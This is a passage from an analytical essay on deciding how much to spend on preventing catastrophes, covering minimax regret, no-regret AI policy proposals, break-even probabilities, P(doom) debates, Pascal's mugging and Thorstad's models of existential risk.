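Someone who follows the rule acts, because the most they can regret is wasting 1. This reasoning is probably what many people mean when they say it is better to prepare for a disaster that never comes than to be unprepared for one that does. It also appears to establish the no-regret claim for any catastrophe much worse than the cost of preventing it.

The rule doesn't account for how likely the work is to help. The table is the same whether the chance of averting the catastrophe is 2% or one in a billion. At one in a billion, the work costs a million times more than it is expected to save, and the rule still selects it.

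Minimax regret can also lead to conflicting choices when there are several precautions. Suppose there are 2,000 possible catastrophes, at most one of which would strike, and each has its own precaution at a cost of 1. A government that applies the rule to each precaution separately would buy all of them, but one that applies it to all of them together would buy none. Buying all 2,000 would mean a regret of 2,000 if no catastrophe was coming, while buying none would mean a regret of 999 at most. Buying only some could mean a regret of more than 999, because the government might pay for those and still miss the one it needed.

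People also rely on forecasts when they decide which states to include. The prevention table left out the state in which the work causes the catastrophe. In that state, acting yields −1,001 and doing nothing yields 0, so acting has a regret of 1,001. Adding this state changes the recommendation from acting to doing nothing, however improbable the state is. Anyone who leaves it out has to judge that it isn't credible.

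A better-known flaw concerns the list of options. Suppose a health ministry is choosing between budget A, which spends a little on pandemic preparedness, and budget B, which spends a lot. Then an official suggests budget C, which sells the existing stockpiles to pay for other things.

| | Pathogen emerges | No pathogen emerges | Largest regret, A and B only | Largest regret with C added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
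| A | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| C | −5 | 13 | – | 11 |

With only A and B available, A's largest regret is 6, because if a pathogen emerges, A scores 0 and B scores 6. B's largest regret is 5, because if none emerges, B scores 5 and A scores 10. So the ministry picks B. Once C is available, the best possible score without a pathogen rises from 10 to 13, so in that case B's regret rises from 5 to 8 and A's from 0 to 3. A's largest regret is still 6, so the ministry now picks A. Adding C has switched its choice from B to A, even though it rejects C and has learned nothing new about pathogens or about what A and B would achieve.

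Decision theorists say that the rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes this as well known. The rule does meet a weaker condition, which is that adding a new option doesn't change the ranking of the original options if one of them is at least as good as the new option in every state. C changes the ranking of A and B because it beats both when no pathogen emerges.

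*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is best in at least one scenario can become the minimax regret choice if someone adds another option with suitable costs. An official who favours such an option could therefore get it chosen by proposing another that they don't intend to adopt. The paper also shows that every regret-based rule has this flaw unless it amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

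The availability of C makes no difference to how many people A or B would save, which is what matters to someone trying to do the most good. One might reply that regret should depend on what else was possible, and a minister whom voters will blame for every missed opportunity does have some reason to care that C was available. This dependence on the available options is a worse problem for the best-option version of the no-regret claim, because nobody can list every alternative use of the money, and under minimax regret an omitted option may change the answer.

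### The lists for AI

Advocates of no-regret AI policies usually list them and rarely calculate regrets. Clark's list includes outside organisations that can measure and evaluate AI systems, government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, investment in chip manufacturing and electricity generation, and better security at leading AI companies.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as a skilled person. The organisation held the roundtable in the US Capitol in September 2025, with about 80 participants. They disagreed about when AGI might arrive, but there was strong agreement on the importance of "no-regrets" steps that don't require "confident predictions about AI timelines or outcomes".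 The report's policy options include war games, more government capacity to test AI systems, and an office to coordinate agencies' responses to AI risks.

Researchers at RAND have made similar proposals. Mazarr and Agachi (2025) conclude *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* with "no-regret steps" that could form the foundation of such a strategy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prioritize avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AGI development takes, and keeping its long-term options open.

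Fist, Khan and colleagues use the phrase more carefully in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, in a sense much closer to the climate one. They are concerned about AI systems that automate AI research, and one of their criteria is that a policy should have low costs or clear benefits even if such automation and its risks prove unlikely. For example, they recommend spending $80 million a year on a system to detect new pathogens early, which would be useful against natural outbreaks even if AI never helped anyone make a biological weapon.

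Many of these measures would gather information about what is coming. Evaluators would measure what AI systems can do, and economic monitoring would track their effects on the economy. The Federation of American Scientists also proposes "signposts" to help officials recognise when AI is approaching more dangerous abilities. These proposals make sense only if the information might change what somebody does later. Their supporters may not need a precise forecast today, but they can't consistently hold that forecasts don't matter.

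### What the lists leave out

Some policies called no-regret have drawbacks that are easy to miss. Clark counts deeper investment in security at AI companies as a no-regret policy. But he also gives a massive increase in security as an example of something one might regret, because it would make work at the companies unpleasant, slow technological progress, and perhaps cause a backlash in which companies later abandoned it. Whether improving security is a no-regret policy therefore depends on how much security one has in mind, and deciding that requires considering how soon the danger might come.

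Investment in chips and electricity has a different problem. The extra electricity would have other uses if AI progress stalled, but the investment could also speed up AI development, which some of the people most worried about catastrophe would count as a harm. In a background paper for the roundtable, Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists warns that accelerating AI may bring economic and military benefits but also intensify arms races. He adds that policies a country would badly need if AGI arrived soon could prove "unnecessary or counterproductive" if progress were slower. His paper covers a wider range of policies than the no-regret steps, which leave much of AI policy undecided.

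The lists also include little about what else the money could do. Fist and colleagues want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's office for testing advanced AI, to have at least $84 million a year. The same money would save about 21,000 people if spent on bed nets, at about $4,000 a life. If Congress didn't fund the office, it probably wouldn't buy nets, but it would spend the money on something else or leave it with taxpayers. A funder with a free choice has to compare the office with the nets, and would have a good deal to regret about funding the office if the risks from AI proved slight.

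Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, answer that the money hardly matters. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI for now while preparing to regulate it competently later, by collecting information from AI companies, protecting whistleblowers, hiring experts and writing rules that they can update quickly. Winter and Bullock think these policies would place a negligible burden on companies. They estimate that one proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. They want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money" on this kind of preparation, and to be just as generous with effort and political capital.

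Their strategy differs from a no-regret list because its main purpose is to keep later choices open. They illustrate this with SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built an advanced model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The legislature would have had to pass another law to change the threshold, whereas a regulator with the power to set it could have done so much sooner. A flexible rule means legislators don't have to predict training costs, though someone still has to notice when those costs change.

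The case for almost unlimited spending does depend on forecasts. Winter and Bullock assume a real possibility that AI will, within ten years, transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They accept that most of their policies would be redundant if progress stalled instead. They argue that even if there is a 95% chance that the money achieves nothing, a 5% chance of "some positive impact" would justify the cost a thousand times over in expectation. That requires a benefit of 20,000 times the cost if the money does help, or $20 trillion for a $1 billion programme. A programme that prevents a catastrophe could be worth that much, but "some positive impact" could be far smaller. The argument therefore needs an estimate of how much each programme would help.

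Winter and Bullock take drawbacks other than expense more seriously. They leave broader emergency powers off their list because a government with more capacity to regulate may use it too early or abuse it. They admit that even their recommendations rest on predictions, and say they aim to minimise uncertainty, since nobody can eliminate it.

The lists may also be too modest. Clark asks whether his no-regret policies would be enough if powerful AI arrived at the end of 2026 or in 2027, and answers "almost certainly not!" It was reasonable to worry about such early dates, since by 2026 Fist and colleagues could describe AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity. Clark's answer also points to a bias in how people make these lists. If they keep only measures that nobody would regret in any future, they exclude those that would help most in the worst future but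 cost a lot in the others. CFG acknowledges that it favoured robust and politically feasible policies over those suited to a particular scenario.

Advocates can reply that modest measures make stronger ones possible. Fist and colleagues think the government could not manage the pace of AI research the way they prefer unless it starts preparing now. Winter and Bullock say that people who want stricter rules should support preparation and keep arguing for the rules. This is a good defence of the lists as a first step, but anyone deciding whether to go further still has to judge how serious the risk is and how soon it may come.

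### Measures one might regret

Besides extreme security, Clark gives two examples of policies that might be right if powerful AI is near but harmful if it isn't. One is publicising or demonstrating specific misuses of AI to get policymakers' attention. If the misuses didn't happen, people might ignore later warnings, and the publicity could give someone the idea. The other is legally requiring third parties to test AI models before release, which would replace the voluntary testing of the time. Clark calls this "extremely costly" because it would slow development and risk a backlash like the one against SB 1047.

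By December 2026, some members of the US Congress wanted to go further than mandatory testing. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

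The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The version she introduced in July also had provisions that would easily qualify as no-regret measures. According to Fist and colleagues, it would have required developers to publish their safety frameworks, send the government confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

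If the risks turned out to be small, legislators would have little reason to regret requiring a few reports, but an approval requirement could have delayed useful products for years. Winter and Bullock also point out that regulations are often hard to reverse. If the risks turned out to be large, the power to stop a release could be worth far more than the reports. So legislators can support the reporting rules while disagreeing widely about the danger, but their views on the MONITOR Act should depend on how likely they think the danger is.

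Legislators also have to allow for the time it takes to set up a regulator. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would not have begun until the middle of 2028, after the dates that worried Clark. If legislators wait until they are sure the danger is close, only the modest measures may be ready in time.

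## How high a risk must be before work on it is worth its cost

If work on a catastrophe has a cost, it is the right choice only when the catastrophe is likely enough. The work is better than the alternative above a break-even probability, so people whose forecasts are all above that probability can agree that the work is worth doing.

Let p be the probability of the catastrophe if nobody does the work, s the share of that probability that the work would remove, and L the number of lives the catastrophe would take. The work then saves p × s × L lives in expectation. If the best alternative use of the money would save B lives, the work is the better choice when

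p × s × L > B

Dividing both sides by s × L gives the break-even probability:

break-even p = B / (s × L)

Suppose a foundation has $1 billion. That would buy far more bed nets than the Congo grant did, and the best places for them would run out, so assume that saving a life costs $5,000. The nets would then save 200,000 people. Suppose also that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and that a $1 billion programme would remove 0.1% of the risk. The break-even probability is then 200,000 / (0.001 × 8 billion), or 2.5%.

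| Forecast of catastrophe | Expected lives saved by the programme | Lives saved by nets | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80,000 | 200,000 | Nets |
| 2.5% | 200,000 | 200,000 | Equal |
| 5% | 400,000 | 200,000 | Programme |
| 50% | 4,000,000 | 200,000 | Programme |

As in the earlier example, the advisers who say 5% and 50% agree on the grant, and the one who says 1% does not.

The assumption that the programme would remove 0.1% of the risk matters as much as the forecast. If it removed 1%, the break-even probability would be 0.25%, and all three advisers could support the programme. If it removed 0.01%, the break-even probability would be 25%, and only the most pessimistic adviser could. Pessimists may also expect less from the programme, since people often think a disaster is likely because they think it is hard to prevent. An adviser who puts the risk at 50% but thinks the programme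 would remove only 0.004% of that risk expects the programme to save 160,000 people, and should choose the nets.

The 2.5% figure tests the best-option version of the no-regret claim against a single rival. The worth-doing version requires a much lower probability, because the programme only has to be worth the money. For a government that values each life at $7 million, $1 billion is worth about 143 lives, and the break-even probability is roughly one in 56,000.

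American regulators do similar calculations when they can't quantify a benefit. NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, describes break-even analysis as estimating the smallest value of the unquantified benefits that would cover the unquantified costs. The White House budget office strongly recommends that agencies report break-even values, according to the law review article *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis*. Officials still have to judge whether the true value is above the threshold, but that is often easier than estimating the value itself.

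### When a better forecast is worth paying for

The foundation could pay for a study of the risk before it chooses. *The Value of Information and Control*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines the value of information as the expected value of the best plan that can use it, minus the expected value of the best plan that can't. This value is never negative, because people can ignore what they learn. It is zero if the best decision would be the same whatever they learned.

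A study that could only show whether the risk is 5% or 50% would not change the decision whether to work on it, even if it ended a long argument among experts.

A study that could show the risk to be below 2.5% may be very valuable. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The average is 3%, so without the study the foundation should fund the programme, which would save 240,000 people in expectation. With the study, it would fund the programme if the risk was 5%, saving 400,000, and buy nets if the risk was 1%, saving 200,000. The average is 300,000, so the information is worth 60,000 lives.

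If the foundation has to pay for the study out of the $1 billion, it could spend up to $200 million on it. If the benefits of both options shrink in proportion to the money, the remaining $800 million would save 240,000 people in expectation, as many as the whole budget would without the study. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains that decision analysts use both measures, the gain in expected utility and the most one should pay.

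Real studies are less reliable than this. If the study gave the right answer 90% of the time, it would be worth 44,000 lives, and at 70% it would be worth 12,000. At 60% it would be worth nothing, because the foundation should still put the risk at 2.6% after the study reported 1%, and so would fund the programme anyway. Similarly, discussion that doesn't change people's forecasts, as in the forecasting tournament, can't improve the choices they base on those forecasts.

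Studying the programme may be just as useful. Suppose everyone agrees that the risk is 10%, but the programme is equally likely to remove 0.1% of it or 0.01%. Learning which figure is right would also be worth 60,000 lives, because at 0.01% the programme would save only 80,000 people and the foundation could switch to nets.

Information can also cost more than it is worth. In one of the textbook's examples, someone can only infer that a fire alarm has gone off from reports that people are leaving the building. Hearing the alarm would be worth 16.3 units, so a relay that costs 20 is not worth installing.

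### The argument over P(doom)

People who work on AI risk often ask each other for their "P(doom)", the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, a blog post by harsimony, argues that the exact figure matters little. Harsimony thinks the probability is plausibly above 1%, while that of any other existential catastrophe, such as one from nuclear war or a pandemic, seems to be below 1%. That would make AI the most important existential risk whether its probability is 1% or 99%. Harsimony also doubts that a different figure would change which projects people should work on, since they probably need to try as many as possible, and quickly.

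Even if AI is the largest existential risk, it may not be the best use of a particular sum of money. In the worked case, the nets are the better use if the forecast is 1%, and the programme is better if it is 99%. A commenter called Dagon made the related point that a funder has to multiply the risk "by the amount of change you think you can have". Harsimony agreed, and accepted Dagon's suggestion that precision beyond the order of magnitude doesn't matter. That claim is more defensible, but as Dagon noted, people don't agree about the order of magnitude either.

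Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on setting priorities, disagreed more strongly. He wrote that he would rather have "robust broadly credible values" for the risk than billions of dollars for reducing it. He said such estimates are critical to setting budgets across causes, and even more so to judging whether an intervention helps or harms. His example was whether to race to build artificial general intelligence, where supporters of racing worry about what a rival might do with the technology and opponents worry about an accident.

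Suppose racing would cut the chance that a rival misuses AI by five percentage points but double the chance of an equally bad accident. If the chance of an accident is 1%, racing raises it to 2%, and the combined risk falls by four points. If the chance of an accident is 20%, racing raises it to 40%, and the combined risk rises by 15 points. Harsimony replied that knowing the risk is above 1% is enough to tell which interventions are good, because in a perfect world a 1% chance of extinction would make everyone very cautious. But the accident risk is at least 1% in both of these cases, and racing makes the world safer in the first and more dangerous in the second.

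Shulman's preference for good estimates over billions of dollars is plausible when the estimates would guide very large budgets. In the worked case, the most informative study was worth a fifth of the budget. Governments and AI companies often spend tens of billions of dollars, and at that ratio a study that guided such spending would be worth billions. It would be worth much less to a small charity that will work on AI safety whatever the study finds.

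Neither side of the exchange gave the probabilities at which decisions would change. *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks for them. It gives an invented example of a useful answer, in which a risk below 2% would favour racing, a risk above 10% would rule it out, and anything in between would make it a last resort. It also asks whether the philosopher Joe Carlsmith changed any of his recommendations when he raised his estimate from about 5% to over 10%. The same increase would not change the decision of the foundation in the worked case.

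Harsimony also made an arithmetic mistake in a reply to Shulman, writing that cutting the risk from 10% to 1% and cutting it from 99% to 90% would both make the expected value of the future ten times as large. That is true only of the second reduction.

| Cut in risk | Chance of survival before | Chance of survival after | Points gained | Survival multiplied by | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
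| 10% to 1% | 90% | 99% | 9 | 1.1 | 90% |
| 99% to 90% | 1% | 10% | 9 | 10 | 9% |

Both cuts add nine percentage points to the chance of survival, so with 8 billion lives at stake, each saves 720 million people in expectation. Harsimony is therefore right that the starting point doesn't matter when comparing these two cuts. But the first requires removing 90% of the risk, and the second only about 9%. If a programme removes the same share of the risk whatever the starting risk, as in the worked case, it saves about ten times as many people when the risk is 99% as when it is 10%.

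### What a government should pay

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters even if future generations don't matter at all. They avoid arguing from the huge number of people who might live in the future, because many voters don't think it would be an overwhelming loss if those people never existed. They also think that argument would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in existential risk, and that no democratic government could keep up such sacrifices.

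They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. (Ord's 3% is for an existential catastrophe and is well above the 1% that harsimony allowed for any risk other than AI.) Together these give a risk of about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade if it stays constant. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

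Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures that includes vaccine prototypes, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and AI safety research. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. This is an absolute reduction, equivalent to about a twentieth of their estimated risk. The benefits come from the following steps:

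| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Reduction in the chance of a catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points |
| Reduction in each American's chance of death, if at least 5 in 9 people die | 0.055 percentage points |
| Expected lives saved among 330 million Americans | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value if the benefit arrives in ten years, discounted at 7% a year | $646 billion |
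| Part of that value that goes to Americans alive today | $517 billion |

The $7 million is the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range for the value of a life, and 7% is the highest of the standard discount rates, so both choices lower the estimated benefits. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is that the measures would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which makes the benefits more than five times the cost. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

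Shulman and Thornley say that their estimates needn't be very accurate, because "it often suffices that the risks exceed some low value". On their cautious figures, the measures break even if they lower the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. If the risk over the decade is 1.85%, they need to remove only about 3% of it. If it is 0.1%, they need to remove about 60%, which seems much less likely. A sceptic who thinks the risk is that low should also reject their assumption that the measures lower it by 0.1 percentage points, since that would mean eliminating the risk entirely. Shulman and Thornley support the assumption by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit the current evidence and consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think the measures would, but acknowledge that a full defence would need more detail.

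Their argument is about the whole set of measures, and some of them may not be worth their cost. They itemise about $320 billion of spending, roughly $300 billion of it for biological threats and $10 billion for AI, although AI accounts for more than half of the estimated risk. They note that experts disagree about what the nuclear measures would do.

For pandemics, Shulman and Thornley have an argument that hardly depends on forecasting unprecedented disasters. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of a pandemic that bad by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. The world has had about one such pandemic per century, a rate of 1% a year, so the measures would have to prevent about one in five. Shulman and Thornley think they easily could. This is close to the climate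 economists' sense of "no regrets", because someone who dismisses engineered pandemics altogether could still support the spending if they believed that the next century will be about as dangerous as the last and that the measures would work.

This is a good case for the worth-doing version, at least for a government that accepts something like these estimates, but it doesn't establish the best-option version. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 5 million people worldwide in expectation, so spending $400 billion to do it would cost at most $80,000 a life. That is cheap by the standards of American safety regulation but up to 16 times the $5,000 in the worked case. Nobody could spend $400 billion on nets at $5,000 a life, but a foundation deciding where to put its next billion dollars could still do better with nets if it counted only people alive today.

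The answer also depends on whose lives the funder counts. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that would cost $1 trillion and lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. They cautiously estimate that it would be worth $646 billion to Americans. That is too little to justify the United States paying for it alone, but the measure would be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

Once spending is justified, a government still has to decide how much to spend, and the right amount depends heavily on the forecast. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates the best share of national income to spend each year on reducing the risk from AI. In the main version of the model, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction within about a decade if nobody spends anything, values a life at $10 million, and gives no weight to future generations.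 Jones also assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's national income would remove half of that removable part.

On these assumptions, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, rises to 23.2% if the risk is 2%, and is zero if the risk is 0.1%. Jones's approximate formula implies a break-even risk of about a third of 1%. People who forecast a risk of 0.5% and people who forecast 1% are both above this, so they can agree that the government should spend something. But their preferred budgets differ by 7.5% of GDP, which is more than $2 trillion a year in the United States. This supports Shulman's point that budgets depend on estimates of the risk.

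Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which the risk varied between 0% and 2% and other inputs varied too. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs, but it was zero in 33.1% of them, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Jones chose the ranges to cover a wide spread of possibilities, so the 33.1% is not the probability that the money would be wasted. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that every credible forecast leads to the same action. In an interview with Stanford's business school, Jones concluded that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026).

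The break-even probability for one catastrophe can also depend on other catastrophes. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argue that governments should consider all catastrophes together, because each is a background risk that affects which other risks are worth taking. Suppose there were a 50% chance that a second disaster would soon kill everyone the foundation's programme had saved, but not the people saved by nets. The programme would be worth half as much, so its break-even probability would double to 5%. If the second disaster would kill both groups, the break-even probability would stay at 2.5%.

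### Pascal's wager

Forecasts wouldn't matter if the break-even probability were zero. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal reached that result in a seventeenth-century argument for believing in God. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* reconstructs it, he began with a form of dominance. Believers gain everything and unbelievers end in misery if God exists, and both are left as they were if God doesn't. Belief is therefore at least as good as unbelief in either case, and Pascal concluded that people should "wager, then, without hesitation" on God's existence.

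Pascal immediately raised the objection that "I may perhaps wager too much". A religious life may involve giving up worldly pleasures, for nothing if God doesn't exist. Belief then no longer dominates, for the same reason that a stockpile of respirators doesn't dominate bed nets.

Pascal responded by turning to expected value. If there is an equal chance of winning and losing, it makes sense to stake one life for the chance to win three, since half of three is more than one. But many people would put the chance that God exists far below a half. Pascal's solution was to make the prize infinite. If p is the probability that God exists, and a and b are the finite values of belief and unbelief in the other cases, then

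EV(belief) = p × ∞ + (1 − p) × a = ∞

while the expected value of unbelief is finite. This holds for any probability above zero, so a believer, a doubter and a near-atheist should all make the same wager. In the formula for the break-even probability, L has become infinite, and dividing B by an infinite number gives zero.

Pascal's wager is hard to apply to human extinction, because almost any policy has some chance of preventing extinction and some chance of causing it. If extinction were infinitely bad, almost every policy would have infinite expected benefits and infinite expected harms, and we couldn't use expected value to choose between them. Critics of Pascal similarly object that there might be other gods who reward and punish different people.

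Economists have had a related dispute about climate change. Martin Weitzman described scenarios with a 5% chance of 10°C of warming by 2200 and a 1% chance of 20°C, and argued that possible losses on that scale could overwhelm an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. *The End of Doom and Cost-Benefit Methodology* recounts William Nordhaus's objection that Weitzman's theorem implied that the world would pay $10 trillion to avoid a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid impact.

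Even a finite loss can make the break-even probability extremely small. If the foundation in the worked case counts 100 trillion future people, its break-even probability falls from 2.5% to one in 500,000. If it counts 10<sup>24</sup>, it falls to one in 5 quadrillion. (These figures treat the size of the future as fixed, although a model by the philosopher David Thorstad suggests that higher risk can shorten the expected future.) Hardly anyone puts the probability of an AI catastrophe or an engineered pandemic that low, so the disagreement about forecasts no longer seems to matter. But the foundation now has to accept that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is worth more than saving 200,000 people for certain.

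### The chance of making the difference

Many people find it hard to treat a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of saving 10<sup>40</sup> lives as equivalent to saving 10<sup>20</sup> lives for certain, even though the expected value is the same. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the equivalence counterintuitive but argues that this doubt shouldn't extend to risks of one in a million or more, because people routinely take precautions and buy insurance against those.

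That is a fair reply to anyone who would ignore every small probability, but ordinary safety measures are more likely to save someone than catastrophe prevention is. If a government lowers each of 330 million people's chance of death by one in a million, it will save about 330 people, and can be fairly sure of saving some. If it funds work with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a single catastrophe, it will almost certainly save nobody.

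Philosophers call an extreme version of the problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises something so valuable in return that handing over the wallet has a high expected value, even though the promise is almost certainly false. Some people dismiss work on AI safety as a Pascal's mugging, and others commonly answer that the chance of an AI catastrophe is too high for it to be one.

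In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) rejects that answer. Imagine that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is almost no chance that he can, but he points out that an enormous number of people are at stake and that the chance of hell is 50%. Thornley thinks this shouldn't persuade you, because what matters is the chance that handing over your wallet changes the outcome, which is still tiny.

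In the break-even formula, the chance that the work averts the catastrophe is p × s, the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the share of that probability that the work removes. The foundation's $1 billion has a one-in-20,000 chance of averting the catastrophe if the forecast is 5%, and a one-in-2,000 chance if it is 50%. In both cases the programme does more good in expectation than the nets, but it is very likely to achieve nothing. Shulman and Thornley's measures are more likely to succeed, with at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a catastrophe on their figures.

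Thornley doesn't think that AI safety is a mugging. He argues that the outcome is still open, and that his readers are at most about four steps removed from the presidents and heads of AI companies who will influence it. That makes their chances much better than the stranger's, but Thornley doesn't estimate them. Knowing someone who knows a president doesn't give a reader much influence over what the president does. Readers would also need to allow for the chance of making things worse.

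One commenter on Thornley's post replied that people who cite a high P(doom) are usually discussing what society should do, and assume that society could greatly reduce the risk. Thornley agreed that a government could have a high chance of averting a catastrophe even when an individual does not. Another commenter pointed out that many tiny contributions can add up to a large change, so a group of altruists could all be better off contributing even if each has almost no chance of being decisive.

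In the worked case, suppose 200,000 donors give $5,000 each to fund the $1 billion programme, and the risk is 5%. Together they have a one-in-20,000 chance of averting the catastrophe. If that chance is divided equally among them, each donor has a one-in-4-billion chance and saves two people in expectation, while the same money spent on nets would save one. A donor who is willing to act on such odds should fund the programme. For a donor who isn't, a more pessimistic forecast would make little difference, because even a 50% risk would only raise the chance to one in 400 million.

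## Why a higher risk need not make the work more valuable

The foundation assumed that the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people however likely it was, so it calculated that the programme saved ten times as many lives at a risk of 50% as at 5%. The calculation changes if future generations also count. If a catastrophe is likely in this century, it may be likely in later centuries too, and then humanity probably has a short future. In that case, preventing a catastrophe now is more urgent but would save fewer future lives. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the second effect can cancel out or outweigh the first.

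### When the risk never changes

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), later revised as *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), extends a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. The model assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that every century carries the same risk, r, of an existential catastrophe. It also treats every such catastrophe as extinction, so nothing of value comes afterwards.

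The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth 4 centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

Now suppose that some work removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If humanity survives, it gets this century, worth v, and then faces the same prospects as before, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r. So

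value of the work = (f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

The risk has cancelled out. Halving it is worth half a century at either level:

| Risk per century | Chance of survival gained by halving this century's risk | Value of surviving this century | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 percentage points | 5 centuries | 0.5 centuries |
| 0.1% | 0.05 percentage points | 1,000 centuries | 0.5 centuries |

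Two people whose forecasts differ two-hundredfold should therefore put the same value on halving the risk. Unlike dominance, this result doesn't require the work to be free, but it does require the work to remove the same fraction of the risk whichever forecast is right. If the work removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less on the more pessimistic forecast. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century if the risk starts at 0.2%, but only a two-hundredth of a century if it starts at 20%.

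The result weakens the usual case for giving this work priority, which relies on a very large future. Even work that eliminated this century's risk would be worth only one century, or 10 billion lives if 10 billion people live in each century. Work that removed a trillionth of the risk would be worth a hundredth of a life. So a funder can't assume that any reduction in existential risk, however small, does more good than every alternative.

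A century is still worth a great deal. The foundation's $1 billion programme would remove 0.1% of the risk, which would save 10 million lives in this model, while nets would save 200,000. The programme would be better as long as it removed more than one part in 50,000 of the risk. A foundation that counted future lives and trusted the 0.1% estimate could ignore the dispute about how high the risk is. But it would be relying on another belief about the future, that the risk will stay the same forever.

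### When the danger passes

Many people who think the risk is high today expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of civilisations that acquire the power to destroy themselves and either perish or pass safely through "the time of perils". Thorstad uses the phrase for the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will drop to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries.

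Suppose the risk is 20% in this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000 centuries, because what follows is fairly safe. Halving this century's risk still adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, so it is worth 100 centuries instead of half of one. In general,

value of the work = f × (risk now) × v / (risk in later centuries)

The present risk no longer cancels out. Halving it is worth 10 centuries if it is 2% instead of 20%, and half a century if it is 0.1%. The later risk is just as important, because the work is worth a tenth as much if that risk is ten times higher.

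The length of the dangerous period matters too. *High Risk, Low Reward* has a general formula, which gives these values, in centuries, for halving this century's risk when the risk is 20% throughout the period:

| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 41 | 14 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 800 | 410 | 135 | 15 | 0.5 |

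Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving each day, because the person could have a long life afterwards. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do today, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

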